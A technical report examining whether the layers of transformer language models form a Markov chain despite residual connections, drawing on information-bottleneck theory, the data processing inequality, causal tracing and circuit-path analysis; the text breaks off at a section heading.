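# Residual connections and the layer-by-layer Markov assumption in transformer language models

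## Layers, the residual stream and what a Markov chain requires

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. People usually draw its layers as a chain in which each layer feeds the next, up to the prediction. But transformers also contain residual connections, or skip connections, which add the input of each block to its output. Each block therefore modifies its input rather than replacing it, and the input to the thirtieth layer is a sum that still includes the third layer's output as one term.

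Researchers have taken three views of how residual connections affect the Markov chain. Some hold that the chain survives intact. Others treat every earlier layer as a direct input to every later one, so that the layers form a dense graph. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a position in between, granting that residual connections "formally couple every layer to all predecessors" but assuming that information flows almost as it would in a chain. The question matters most to people who try to explain why a model gave a particular output, because many of their methods work back through the model one layer at a time. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "layer".

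### Inside a decoder-only transformer

This report covers decoder-only transformers, which include GPT-3 and most later chat models. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Gemma 3-4B, one of six models that Qasim, Zhang and colleagues tested in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), uses 2,560 numbers per token and has 34 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

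Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Information moves from one token position to another only in this step. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

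A normalisation step precedes each part. In the common version, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Only the copy that enters the attention or MLP block goes through this step. The original vector travels around the block unchanged, and the block's output joins it on the other side. If $h^{(l)}$ stands for the vectors after $l$ layers, then, as Qasim and colleagues write out in full, the next layer computes

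$$\hat{h}^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

$$h^{(l+1)} = \hat{h}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}^{(l)})\big)$$

For most purposes the two lines collapse into one:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + g\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $g$ is everything that the layer adds, attention and MLP together. Each layer has its own weights and so its own $g$. Applying the equation over and over, starting from the embeddings $h^{(0)}$, gives

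$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + w^{(1)} + w^{(2)} + \dots + w^{(l)}$$

where $w^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ added.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe every layer as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, and these terms are still in use. A write is the vector that one layer, attention head or MLP adds to the stream. They show that the matrix that combines the heads splits into one block per head, so the heads' outputs add up and each head has its own write.

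A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing directions that earlier layers had filled. If nothing cancels the output, a much later layer can read it directly, without help from the layers between. The possibility of such direct readings is why people doubt that the layers form a Markov chain.

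### Three things called "layer l"

Someone who says that layer 12 depends only on layer 11 may have any of three quantities in mind.

The largest choice of state is the full residual stream after layer $l$, at all token positions together. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in Gemma 3-4B, that is 1,000 vectors of 2,560 numbers. The update equation takes only this state as input, which is the core of the argument that the layers form a Markov chain.

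Much practical work looks at a smaller quantity, the state at one position. A researcher might record the vector above the last word of a prompt, layer by layer, and treat the series as the model's progress towards an answer. This series is in general not a chain, because attention brings in material from other positions. Two prompts could produce the same vector at the last position after layer 11 and different vectors there after layer 12, simply because the earlier words differ. (The first position is an exception. No token precedes it, so attention there has only itself to draw on.)

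The remaining candidate is the write, $w^{(l)}$, which many people mean by a layer's output. Layer 12 computes its write from the sum of the embeddings and all eleven earlier writes, and the eleventh write alone does not determine that sum. The sequence of writes is therefore not a Markov chain, regardless of attention and even for a text of a single token.

So the claim that the next layer depends only on the previous one is true of the full state but generally false of the other two quantities. People disagree about the claim because they mean different quantities, and papers do not always make clear which one is meant.

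### The definition and the data processing inequality

A trained network has fixed weights and, in the usual analysis, no randomness of its own. The randomness comes from the input. Draw a text $X$ at random and run the model on it, and whatever quantity one has chosen to track becomes a series of random variables $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on, one per layer. These form a Markov chain in depth if each variable is independent of all earlier ones given its immediate predecessor:

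$$P(T_{l+1} \mid T_l, T_{l-1}, \dots, T_1, X) = P(T_{l+1} \mid T_l)$$

The main reason to want this property is a theorem about information. The mutual information between $X$ and $T$ measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about $X$ disappears on learning $T$:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin it down, and $H(X \mid T)$ is the number that remain for someone who already has $T$. The data processing inequality holds that for any Markov chain $X \to T_1 \to T_2$,

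$$I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2)$$

The inequality follows from the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information that $T_1$ and $T_2$ jointly provide about $X$ equals both $I(X;T_1) + I(X;T_2 \mid T_1)$ and $I(X;T_2) + I(X;T_1 \mid T_2)$. In a Markov chain, $I(X;T_2 \mid T_1)$ is zero because $T_2$ provides no further information about $X$ once $T_1$ is known. Since $I(X;T_1 \mid T_2)$ cannot be negative, $I(X;T_1) \geq I(X;T_2)$.

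Suppose $X$ is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its entropy is two bits. If $T_1$ records only whether $X$ is odd, it holds one bit of information about $X$, and nothing computed from $T_1$ alone can hold more. If $T_2$ also receives $X$ by another route, that limit no longer applies to $T_2$.

The theorem implies that a rise in information from one layer to the next shows that the chosen variables do not form a Markov chain, provided the measurement is sound. A steady fall is only weak evidence that they do, because variables that violate the Markov condition can lose information too.

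Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, explains why the mutual information between input and layer is hard to measure. With continuous inputs and common smooth activation functions, the true value is infinite at every layer, whatever the weights. With a finite set of $n$ equally likely inputs, it is $\log n$ at every layer throughout training if the network never maps two inputs to the same point. In both cases the data processing inequality holds trivially, because the mutual information is the same at every layer. Experimenters get estimates that vary by rounding the activations into bins or adding noise, and these estimates depend partly on that choice.

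The same fact makes the statistical definition too easy to satisfy. If the value at some layer uniquely identifies the input, everything else in the network is a fixed function of that value, and independence holds trivially, with or without skip connections. For transformers, it is more useful to apply a stricter, computational test of whether the network's own remaining operations can produce the variable at layer $l+1$ from the variable at layer $l$ alone. A sequence that passes this test is also a Markov chain in the statistical sense, but not every statistical Markov chain passes the test.

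### Where the assumption came from

The chain entered deep learning theory through the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. In March 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky, in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to analyse neural networks in these terms. Their networks were plain feed-forward ones, in which each layer computes

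$$h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

with $W_k$ a matrix of weights, $b_k$ a constant vector and $\sigma$ the S-shaped sigmoid function. The previous layer is the only thing on the right-hand side that varies with the input. They concluded that the layers form a Markov chain, and that information about the correct answer, once a layer has lost it, cannot reappear higher up. For these networks the conclusion is simply correct.

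Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied the idea in experiments. They treated each whole layer as one random variable, which for a plain network is the full state. Their networks were tiny, with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and up to seven fully connected hidden layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. They sorted each neuron's activation into 30 bins, computed the mutual information directly, and averaged over 50 random initialisations. Information fell from layer to layer, as the theorem requires. The paper became famous for a different claim, that training first fits the data and then compresses the input. Critics have since attributed the compression to the binning, but this dispute doesn't affect the Markov chain, because none of these networks had skip connections.

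Later theory relied more heavily on the assumption. Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, used a stronger form of the inequality, in which each layer that loses information multiplies the remaining information by a factor below one. From this they derived a bound on the gap between training error and test error that shrinks exponentially with the number of such layers. The multiplication requires the Markov chain because, if information can bypass a layer, that layer's factor no longer limits how much reaches the layers above. The assumption is still used for networks it suits, and *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies the inequality layer by layer to plain MLPs.

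Residual connections became standard because they made deep networks easier to train, a problem unrelated to the Markov assumption. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, published by He, Zhang and colleagues in December 2015, nine months after Tishby and Zaslavsky's paper, reported that adding layers to plain networks, those without residual connections, could make them worse. On a small image dataset, a plain 56-layer network had a higher training error than a plain 20-layer one, so overfitting could not be the cause. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, a plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of validation images wrong, against 27.94% for 18 layers. The deeper network could in principle match the shallower one if its extra layers just copied their input, but training failed to find that solution.

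Kaiming He and colleagues made copying the default. A block outputs $y = F(x) + x$, so if it should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push $F$ towards zero. With these skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, below the 27.88% of the 18-layer residual network. They doubted that vanishing gradients (training signals that fade on their way back through many layers) had caused the problem, since their plain networks already used a normalisation that prevented this fading. Transformers use the same addition, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the original residual networks applied a nonlinear function to the sum, whereas the transformer's residual stream is purely additive.

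Once skip connections became common, the older theory needed adjustment. Alomrani wrote that residual connections "break the Markov chain assumption" and tested this on a six-layer network much like those of 2017, with one skip from layer 3 to layer 5. Early in training, layer 5 held more information about the input than layer 4 did. He trained a single network once, so the evidence is thin, but the result is unsurprising because layer 3 feeds layer 5 directly. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (Lee and Bajić, 2021) reports the same pattern in a larger image-segmentation network with four long skips. Early in training, information about the input rose at the layers where a skip rejoined the main path.

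A finding in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) suggests a way to interpret these results. The paper measures how closely each layer's representation resembles the one at the output in DenseNets, image networks in which each layer inside a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. The resemblance rises and falls inside a block, but it rises steadily when measured only at the transitions between blocks. Skip connections inside a block bypass the measured layer and carry information that the measurement omits, while none bypass the transitions. Similarly, layer 4 in Alomrani's network is an incomplete variable, but the sum of layers 3 and 4 that enters layer 5 is complete. A transformer forms such a sum at every layer.

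### Terms for measuring influence

Attribution means assigning shares of a model's output, or of some internal value, to inputs, layers, components or routes through the network. Ablation replaces a component's write with zero, an average or its value on another input. Patching replaces an internal value with the one the model computed on a different input, to see what changes. A component's total effect is the change in the output when we alter it and let everything after it respond. Its direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component.

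All of these require choosing whether to alter the full state, one position or one write. Patching the full state after layer 11 replaces everything the later layers receive, whereas patching only the eleventh write leaves the embeddings and the ten earlier writes unchanged. The distinction between direct and total effects also depends on skip connections. In a network without them, such as Tishby and Zaslavsky's, a middle layer has no direct effect on the output because everything it computes must pass through the layers above.

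## The case that the layers do form a chain

The case for the chain rests on the fact that a standard transformer has no path between layers that bypasses the residual stream. What layer 3 writes reaches layer 30 only as part of the state after layer 29. Skip connections therefore change what the state contains without creating a path around it.

A transformer's layers form a chain whose full state is the same size after the last layer as before the first. The fixed size matters because any deterministic network satisfies the Markov condition if its state includes the outputs of all earlier layers. Inside a DenseNet block, the state would have to include something like this full history, so it would grow with every layer.

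### From one layer's state to the output

Fix the text, keep the full state after layer $l$, and delete everything the model computed before it. Let $h_p$ be the vector at position $p$. Layer $l+1$ normalises each vector to get $n_p = \mathrm{Norm}(h_p)$, and each attention head then computes

$$q_p = R_p W_Q n_p, \qquad k_p = R_p W_K n_p, \qquad v_p = W_V n_p$$

The $W$ matrices are fixed weights. $R_p$ is a rotation that many current models use to encode position, and it depends only on the number $p$. The attention weights $\alpha_{pj}$, for positions $j$ up to $p$, and the head's output then follow:

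$$\alpha_{pj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. An output matrix turns the heads' results into the attention write, and adding this to $h_p$ gives $\hat{h}_p$. The MLP receives $\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_p)$, and its write completes the new state.

Every quantity in this calculation comes from the state after layer $l$ or from weights that are the same for all inputs. The same holds for layer $l+2$, which starts from the state just computed, and so on up to the unembedding. If $F_k$ stands for everything layer $k$ does to the full state, skips included, and $U$ for the final normalisation and unembedding, then

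$$P(\text{next token}) = U\big(F_L(\cdots F_{l+2}(F_{l+1}(h^{(l)}))\cdots)\big)$$

The right-hand side contains no earlier state. Qasim and colleagues call this the residual Markov property. The vectors at all positions after a given layer determine the next-token distribution, regardless of how the model computed them. They prove this by the induction above.

*Rethinking Skip Connection Model as a Learnable Markov Chain* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) treats the running sum as the state and each block's addition to it as a step. It counts attention and the MLP as two steps because each has its own skip connection, so the Markov property also holds halfway through a layer. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (Qi, 2025) proves this property for residual image networks and extends it to transformers by treating the whole matrix of token vectors as the state. Since each layer has its own weights,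 predicting the next state also requires knowing which layer comes next.

### A test that could not fail

Qasim and colleagues also ran experiments on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They rebuilt each layer's keys and values from the residual stream entering that layer and compared them with the ones the model had stored. The difference was exactly zero in every layer with ordinary full attention.

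Their direct test of the Markov property was smaller. They ran SmolLM2-135M on a donor prompt asking for the capital of Australia and a recipient prompt asking what language people speak in France. At each of the 30 layers in turn, they replaced the recipient's state with the donor's and let the model continue. It answered "Canberra" every time. They also compared the patched output with the donor's own output using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it was zero at every layer. They report the same result for all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and, in a figure caption, for four models.

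The result had to be zero because, once the donor's vectors fill every position, nothing of the recipient's run remains, and the upper layers repeat the calculation they had already done for the donor. Qasim and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark, explaining that the result is exact because the same weights process the continuation. A network with random weights would give the same result. The experiment therefore confirms an identity that follows from the architecture, and it provides no evidence about what trained models have learned. Testing only one pair of prompts is not a weakness, because more pairs would have added nothing.

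Such a test can still expose mistakes in an implementation. In 29 of Gemma 3-4B's 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues ran the model without its stored keys and values, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance level. They attribute the failure to their simple recomputation, which ignored the window's position numbering and its limits on which tokens attention may use. Those rules are part of the layer and are the same for every text, so the failure is not evidence against the Markov property. But the claim that the state determines the next layer does assume that the layer is applied exactly as the model applies it.

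### Where the property stops

The argument works only when it includes the vectors at all the positions that attention can reach. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at positions 1 to $t$ form a chain for any $t$. The vectors at a single position generally do not form a chain by themselves.

A recent theorem seems to contradict this. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights of measure zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors, then show that ordinary gradient descent does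 not move a randomly initialised model into the measure-zero set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof does not cover operations such as quantisation, which rounds numbers and can make two vectors identical.

If the last position's vector identifies the whole prompt, then it determines everything the model will compute, and the series of last-position vectors satisfies the statistical definition of a Markov chain. But the series still fails the computational test, because layer 12 cannot run on that one vector. Someone with only that vector would have to work out the entire prompt and start again from the embeddings. The recovery algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues takes the vectors at all positions and moves from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the vector there. They leave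 efficient recovery from only the final vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the matrix of vectors at all positions.

A separate limit applies when the model generates text. The state after layer 20 determines the next token, but once that token is appended, the model must process it from layer 1 upwards. At each layer, the model needs the earlier tokens' keys and values for that layer, which it usually keeps in memory in the KV cache. From the state after layer 20, the model can compute the keys and values for layer 21 and above, but not those for layers 1 to 20, because it has no operation that runs from later layers to earlier ones.

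This limit affects the proposal that Qasim and colleagues base on the Markov property. They want to replace the cache, which takes 136 KB per token on Gemma 3-4B, with one 5 KB residual vector per token. Their formulas rebuild each layer's keys and values from that layer's residual stream, and they say that a saved vector serves the layers downstream of it. One vector per token can therefore serve all layers only if it is the embedding. Saving the embedding amounts to keeping the text and running the model over it again.

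A summary of the state need not be Markov, even when the full state is. Suppose the state is a pair of independent coin flips $(a, b)$ and each layer swaps them. The pairs form a Markov chain. But if we record only the first entry, we get $a$, then $b$, then $a$ again, so the third value depends on the first even when we know the second. Information about $a$ seems to vanish and come back, although the full state held it throughout.

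The same thing can happen with real measurements such as the logit lens, whose prediction at one layer does not determine its prediction at the next. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the normalisation discards the length of the vector, so a state and a copy of it scaled up by two give the same prediction. The next layer's attention also normalises its input, so it adds the same vector to both states. This turns the shorter state further than the longer one, so the two can then give different predictions.

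The output of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, also discards most of the state, as does an average over tokens. A sparse autoencoder approximates the state as a combination of a few learned features, so its reconstruction leaves out a remainder that later layers still receive. Some of these summaries may behave almost like chains, but showing this takes evidence about the particular model, because it does not follow from the identity.

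### What the chain allows

Because of the Markov property, a researcher who replaces the full state at a layer boundary knows that no signal from the original run reaches the layers above. The researcher can also study those layers as a separate function of that state, without asking how the lower layers produced it.

Because the layers form a chain, the data processing inequality implies that the full state after layer 20 cannot contain information about the text that the full state after layer 10 lacked. If a probe on the full state detects a property more easily at layer 20, the layers between have made that property easier to extract. Most probes read a single position, where attention may also have brought in the information from other positions.

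A probe's score does not always reflect how much information its inputs contain, as an experiment by Liang and colleagues shows. They trained two probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. One used features of the residual stream, and the other used the same features plus features of the separate writes. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a question-answering dataset, the probe with the extra features scored slightly lower, 0.960 against 0.965 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding features cannot remove information, so the drop must come from the probe or its training.

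Qi uses the property to treat depth as time. At each layer, an imagined controller either stops and predicts from the current state or runs another layer. Its reward for stopping at layer $l$ is $g(h^{(l)}) - c\,l$, where $g$ scores the quality of the state and $c$ is a fixed penalty per layer. Because the states form a chain, the best decision depends only on the current state and the layer number. Qi then proves that the best stopping depth has a finite average even in a network with unlimited layers, and presents this as a consequence of writes that shrink with depth. The proof does not use that assumption. If $g$ has an upper limit and $c$ is positive, running forever is a bad policy however large the writes are. The experiments use an image network, ResNet-50, so they don't test the framework on transformers. Depth can still be described as time despite these problems, because that description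 needs only the update equation. Qi also takes the limit of infinitely many small layers, where the update becomes a differential equation.

### A sum does not record who wrote it

Suppose that in one case layer 3 writes a vector $v$ and layer 7 writes nothing, and in a second case layer 3 writes nothing and layer 7 writes $v$. If all other writes are the same, the states after layer 7 are identical, and the model does the same thing from then on. Subtracting layer 3's write from that state would remove $v$ in the first case and change nothing in the second, but no analysis of the state alone can tell which case occurred.

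Liang and colleagues make this point in general terms. Adding the writes to form the state preserves their total but discards how it divides among components. Any quantity that differs between two divisions with the same total, such as attribution to components, is therefore not a function of the state. This does not conflict with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. For one trained model, the state may identify the prompt, and anyone who knows the prompt can run the model again and record each write, but that record comes from the second run. In practice, researchers usually have the model and can easily save the writes as it runs, though they are then using information beyond the state.

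In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to investigate where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single vector, at one position and one layer, to its value in the normal run. If the right answer became more likely again, that vector carried something needed for the answer.

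Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Causal tracing is informative because it restores only part of the state. If Meng and colleagues had restored the full state at any layer, they would have recovered all 18.6 points, by the same identity that made the Canberra test come out at zero.

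But the 8.7 points do not show which component was responsible, because the vector at layer 15 is the sum of an embedding and about thirty writes. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP writes and attention writes separately. At the last subject token, MLP writes recovered up to 6.6 points and attention writes only 1.6. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), repeated the analysis on a larger model, GPT-J, and describes the procedure. The residual stream was restored one vector at a time, but MLP and attention writes were restored in runs of ten layers, so their scores do not isolate the effect of any one layer.

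Meng and colleagues then restored the vector at one layer while holding the MLP writes at that position to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention produced no such change. So the early vectors mattered mainly through what the middle MLPs later wrote. This is good evidence that those MLPs take part in recalling facts, but it came from intervening on the writes and could not have come from the trace of the residual stream.

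Meng and colleagues then successfully changed facts by altering the weights of a single MLP in the middle layers that tracing had picked out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that tracing results did not help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits succeeded across a wide range of layers, and an edit to one layer could override what five or ten others had accumulated. The paper concludes that tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not where to intervene to change it. This is unsurprising because later layers respond to the total in the residual stream. An edit can succeed at any layer that can change that total enough before they read it.

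## The case that every earlier layer is a direct input

The Markov property concerns the full state. The same transformer looks different if we take the writes as the variables. Layer $l+1$ computes its write from the running sum of the embeddings and all earlier writes:

$$w^{(l+1)} = g_{l+1}\big(h^{(0)} + w^{(1)} + \dots + w^{(l)}\big)$$

The right-hand side includes every earlier write, so layer 3's write is as direct an input to layer 30 as layer 29's is. If we draw an arrow from each write to every computation that uses it, each layer has arrows from all its predecessors. For the 34 layers of Gemma 3-4B, plus the embeddings and the output as two more nodes, this gives 630 arrows, compared with 35 in a chain.

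A layer cannot handle these inputs separately, though. It receives only their sum and multiplies all of it by the same matrices, so it can give more weight to layer 3's write than to layer 29's only if the two point in different directions. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention head often works with just 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so two heads can pass information through dimensions that others don't use. But halfway up a 50-layer model, by their count, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many writes must overlap.

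The dense graph depends on choosing writes as the nodes. The essay *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* draws the same graph with states as the nodes, and this is a mistake. It starts from the identity

$$h^{(j)} = h^{(i)} + w^{(i+1)} + \dots + w^{(j)}$$

and infers a direct edge from state $i$ to every later state $j$, because $h^{(i)}$ appears in the formula. But anyone who has $h^{(j-1)}$ can compute $h^{(j)}$ without $h^{(i)}$. The essay also notes that the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one contains the identity matrix. That shows influence, which travels along a chain too. With states as nodes, the graph is a single line.

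The essay then proposes cosine similarity between states as a measure of how strongly two layers connect. States resemble each other simply because they share terms. If the layers between two states add a vector half as long as the earlier state and at right angles to it, the cosine is still 0.89. The essay acknowledges that similarity is only a correlation and recommends interventions as a better basis for the edges.

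### Where a missing bit can come from

A network whose state is a single number shows how the choice of variable affects the data processing inequality. Let the input $x_0$ be −1 or +1 with equal probability, so it carries one bit. Layer 1 writes the square of its input, and layer 2 writes a copy of its input.

| Quantity | If $x_0 = -1$ | If $x_0 = +1$ | Bits about $x_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1's write | 1 | 1 | 0 |
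| Sum after layer 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2's write | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum after layer 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The first write carries zero bits of information about the input and the second carries one, which is impossible in a Markov chain. Layer 2 gets the bit from $x_0$, which bypasses layer 1 through the skip connection and arrives as a term of the sum. Without the skip connection, layer 2 would receive 1 in both cases and could not distinguish them. The running sum holds one bit throughout, as the inequality allows.

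Someone who recorded only what each layer of this network writes might conclude that layer 2 had created information. Experiments on real networks with skip connections can be misread in the same way, so it matters which variable each one measured.

### What the information experiments measured

Alomrani argues that residual connections stop hidden layers from being "bottlenecks". This is true of what a layer adds to the running sum, because information can go around that addition, but it is not true of the sum itself.

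Lee and Bajić trained a U-Net to outline cell nuclei in microscope images and recorded the activation of each of its 23 layers separately. A U-Net stores some early activations and feeds them into much later layers. Halfway through the network, the complete state is therefore the current activation plus every stored activation not yet used, but Lee and Bajić did not include the stored ones. The early rises in information they reported came at layers 11, 14, 17 and 20, where the four stored activations rejoin the main path.

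The position of these rises makes them more convincing. Estimates of mutual information can violate the inequality by accident. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites an earlier study of VGG16, a plain image network without skip connections, whose estimates obeyed the inequality at every layer except one. VGG16's layers form a chain, so the exception must come from the estimation. One rise in a U-Net could have the same cause, but four rises at the four merge points are hard to explain that way.

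Lee and Bajić then retrained the U-Net with some of the skips removed. Without the longest one, from layer 1 to layer 20, the network reached its best accuracy as quickly as the original, after 2,000 to 3,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Without the two longest it needed about 8,000, and without the three longest it had not reached it after 10,000. They had predicted this order from their measurements, which showed that layer 17 already held as much information about the output as any other layer, so the longest skip had nothing to add. An arrow in the graph therefore shows that a layer can use an earlier one directly, but not whether it learns to do so in training. For transformers, finding that out requires measuring how far apart dependent layers are.

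Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, avoided the problem by recording a residual image network's activations at points that no skip connection passes over. These were the ends of its three groups of blocks and the output of the final pooling step. Each recording is therefore a complete state, and the inequality applies. They trained a second network to reconstruct the image from the recorded activations, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

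During training, information about the image fell from its peak by 267 nats at the end of the second group, 120 at the end of the third and 67 after pooling (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Each drop occurred over training at a single layer, so these drops neither support nor contradict a chain across layers. Information about the correct class ended roughly equal at the ends of all three groups. That fits the inequality, which allows layers to preserve information as well as lose it.

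Two other studies do not test the Markov assumption, though they can appear to. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) followed residual networks of 20 to 110 layers through training. It computed the standard information measure only at the output layer, which has ten numbers, so those results cannot show whether information rises or falls between layers.

The other is the main experiment by Spiridonov and colleagues. For nearly every convolutional layer in nine image networks, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the small patch of input that the layer had just processed, and measured the share of the patch's variance it recovered. In seven of the nine networks, including ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the decoders for layers whose filters cover more than one pixel recovered nearly all of the variance at the start of the network but only 10% to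 40% at the end. In a residual network, a low score does not mean that the network has lost anything, because the score describes a convolution inside a block, and whatever that convolution discards still travels around the block and joins its output.

Some designers have used the data processing inequality as a reason to add skip connections. In *D2RL*, Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) attached a copy of the original input to the input of each hidden layer in networks that control simulated robots. They describe this as overcoming the inequality. But the enlarged vectors, each with its copy of the input, form a Markov chain and obey the inequality, which allows information to stay constant from one layer to the next.

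Sinha and colleagues measured the robots' performance, not information. Their design usually did better than a plain network, but their results cast doubt on the explanation that the gains came simply from keeping the input available. Ordinary residual connections also keep it available, yet the version that used them had a lower average score than the plain network on all six tasks with camera images after 100,000 training steps.

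### Splitting the output into paths

The sum of writes has one term per layer, plus one for the embeddings. If the layers are linear, we can split the output further into one term per path. A path runs from input to output, going either through or around each layer.

Suppose the input is 1, layer 1 writes 0.5 times its input and layer 2 writes 0.4 times its input. The sum after layer 1 is 1.5, so layer 2 writes 0.6 and the output is 2.1. Multiplying out the two layers gives

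$$(1 + 0.4)(1 + 0.5) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2$$

The 1 comes from the input that went around both layers, the 0.5 from the path through layer 1 alone, and the 0.4 from the path through layer 2 alone. The path through both layers, which is the only path in a chain without skip connections, supplies the remaining 0.2, less than 10% of the output. These shares depend on the numbers chosen. If each layer wrote three times its input, the path through both would supply 9 of 16, or 56%.

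The example also separates direct from total effects. Layer 1's direct effect on the output is 0.5. Removing the layer lowers the output from 2.1 to 1.4, so its total effect is 0.7. The other 0.2 is layer 1's indirect effect through layer 2, which takes layer 1's output as part of its input.

Elhage and colleagues apply the same expansion to small transformers that have attention but no MLPs, and leave normalisation out of their equations. Let $t_j$ be a vector that marks which token stands at position $j$, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding. For head $a$, let $W_{OV}^{a}$ be the product of its output and value matrices, and $\alpha^{a}_{pj}$ the weight it gives to position $j$ from position $p$. For a model with one layer, the scores for the next token at position $p$ are

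$$W_U W_E\, t_p \;+\; \sum_a \sum_{j \le p} \alpha^{a}_{pj}\, W_U W_{OV}^{a} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the path around the layer. It depends on the current token alone, so it can only help predict tokens that often follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term is the path through one head.

The attention weights depend on the tokens, so this formula is not linear in the tokens. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and using them as constants in the second. In the second run, the scores are a linear function of the tokens and the division into paths is exact.

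A second layer adds paths that pass through one head in each layer. To measure how much these paths matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with frozen attention, substituting saved head outputs so that only paths up to a given length remained. Allowing the two-head paths improved the model's predictions very little. Most of the heads' contribution came from paths through a single head.

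The second layer also depends on the first to determine where it attends. The same two-layer model contains induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, an induction head attends to the earlier B and predicts B again. It can find that B because a first-layer head has written, at B's position, that the token before it was A. The induction head's keys include this information, so it determines where the head attends. The experiment froze the attention weights at their recorded values, so it did not measure this contribution and does not show that the second layer hardly needs the first.

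For connections between particular layers, Elhage and colleagues use what they call virtual weights. If layer $a$ writes through an output matrix $W_O^{(a)}$ and a later layer $b$ reads through an input matrix $W_I^{(b)}$, the product

$$W_I^{(b)} W_O^{(a)}$$

acts like a set of weights running straight from $a$ to $b$. It exists for every pair of layers, however many lie between them. Its size, compared with the sizes of the two matrices, indicates how well what $a$ writes lines up with what $b$ reads.

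This comparison uses only the weights, so it shows what one layer could read from another, but not what it reads on a given prompt. Path patching tests particular routes on particular prompts. The comparison is also easy to get wrong. A software bug affected the published diagram of these sizes, and a later correction found more connections between heads than the original had shown. Two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

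### Residual networks as ensembles

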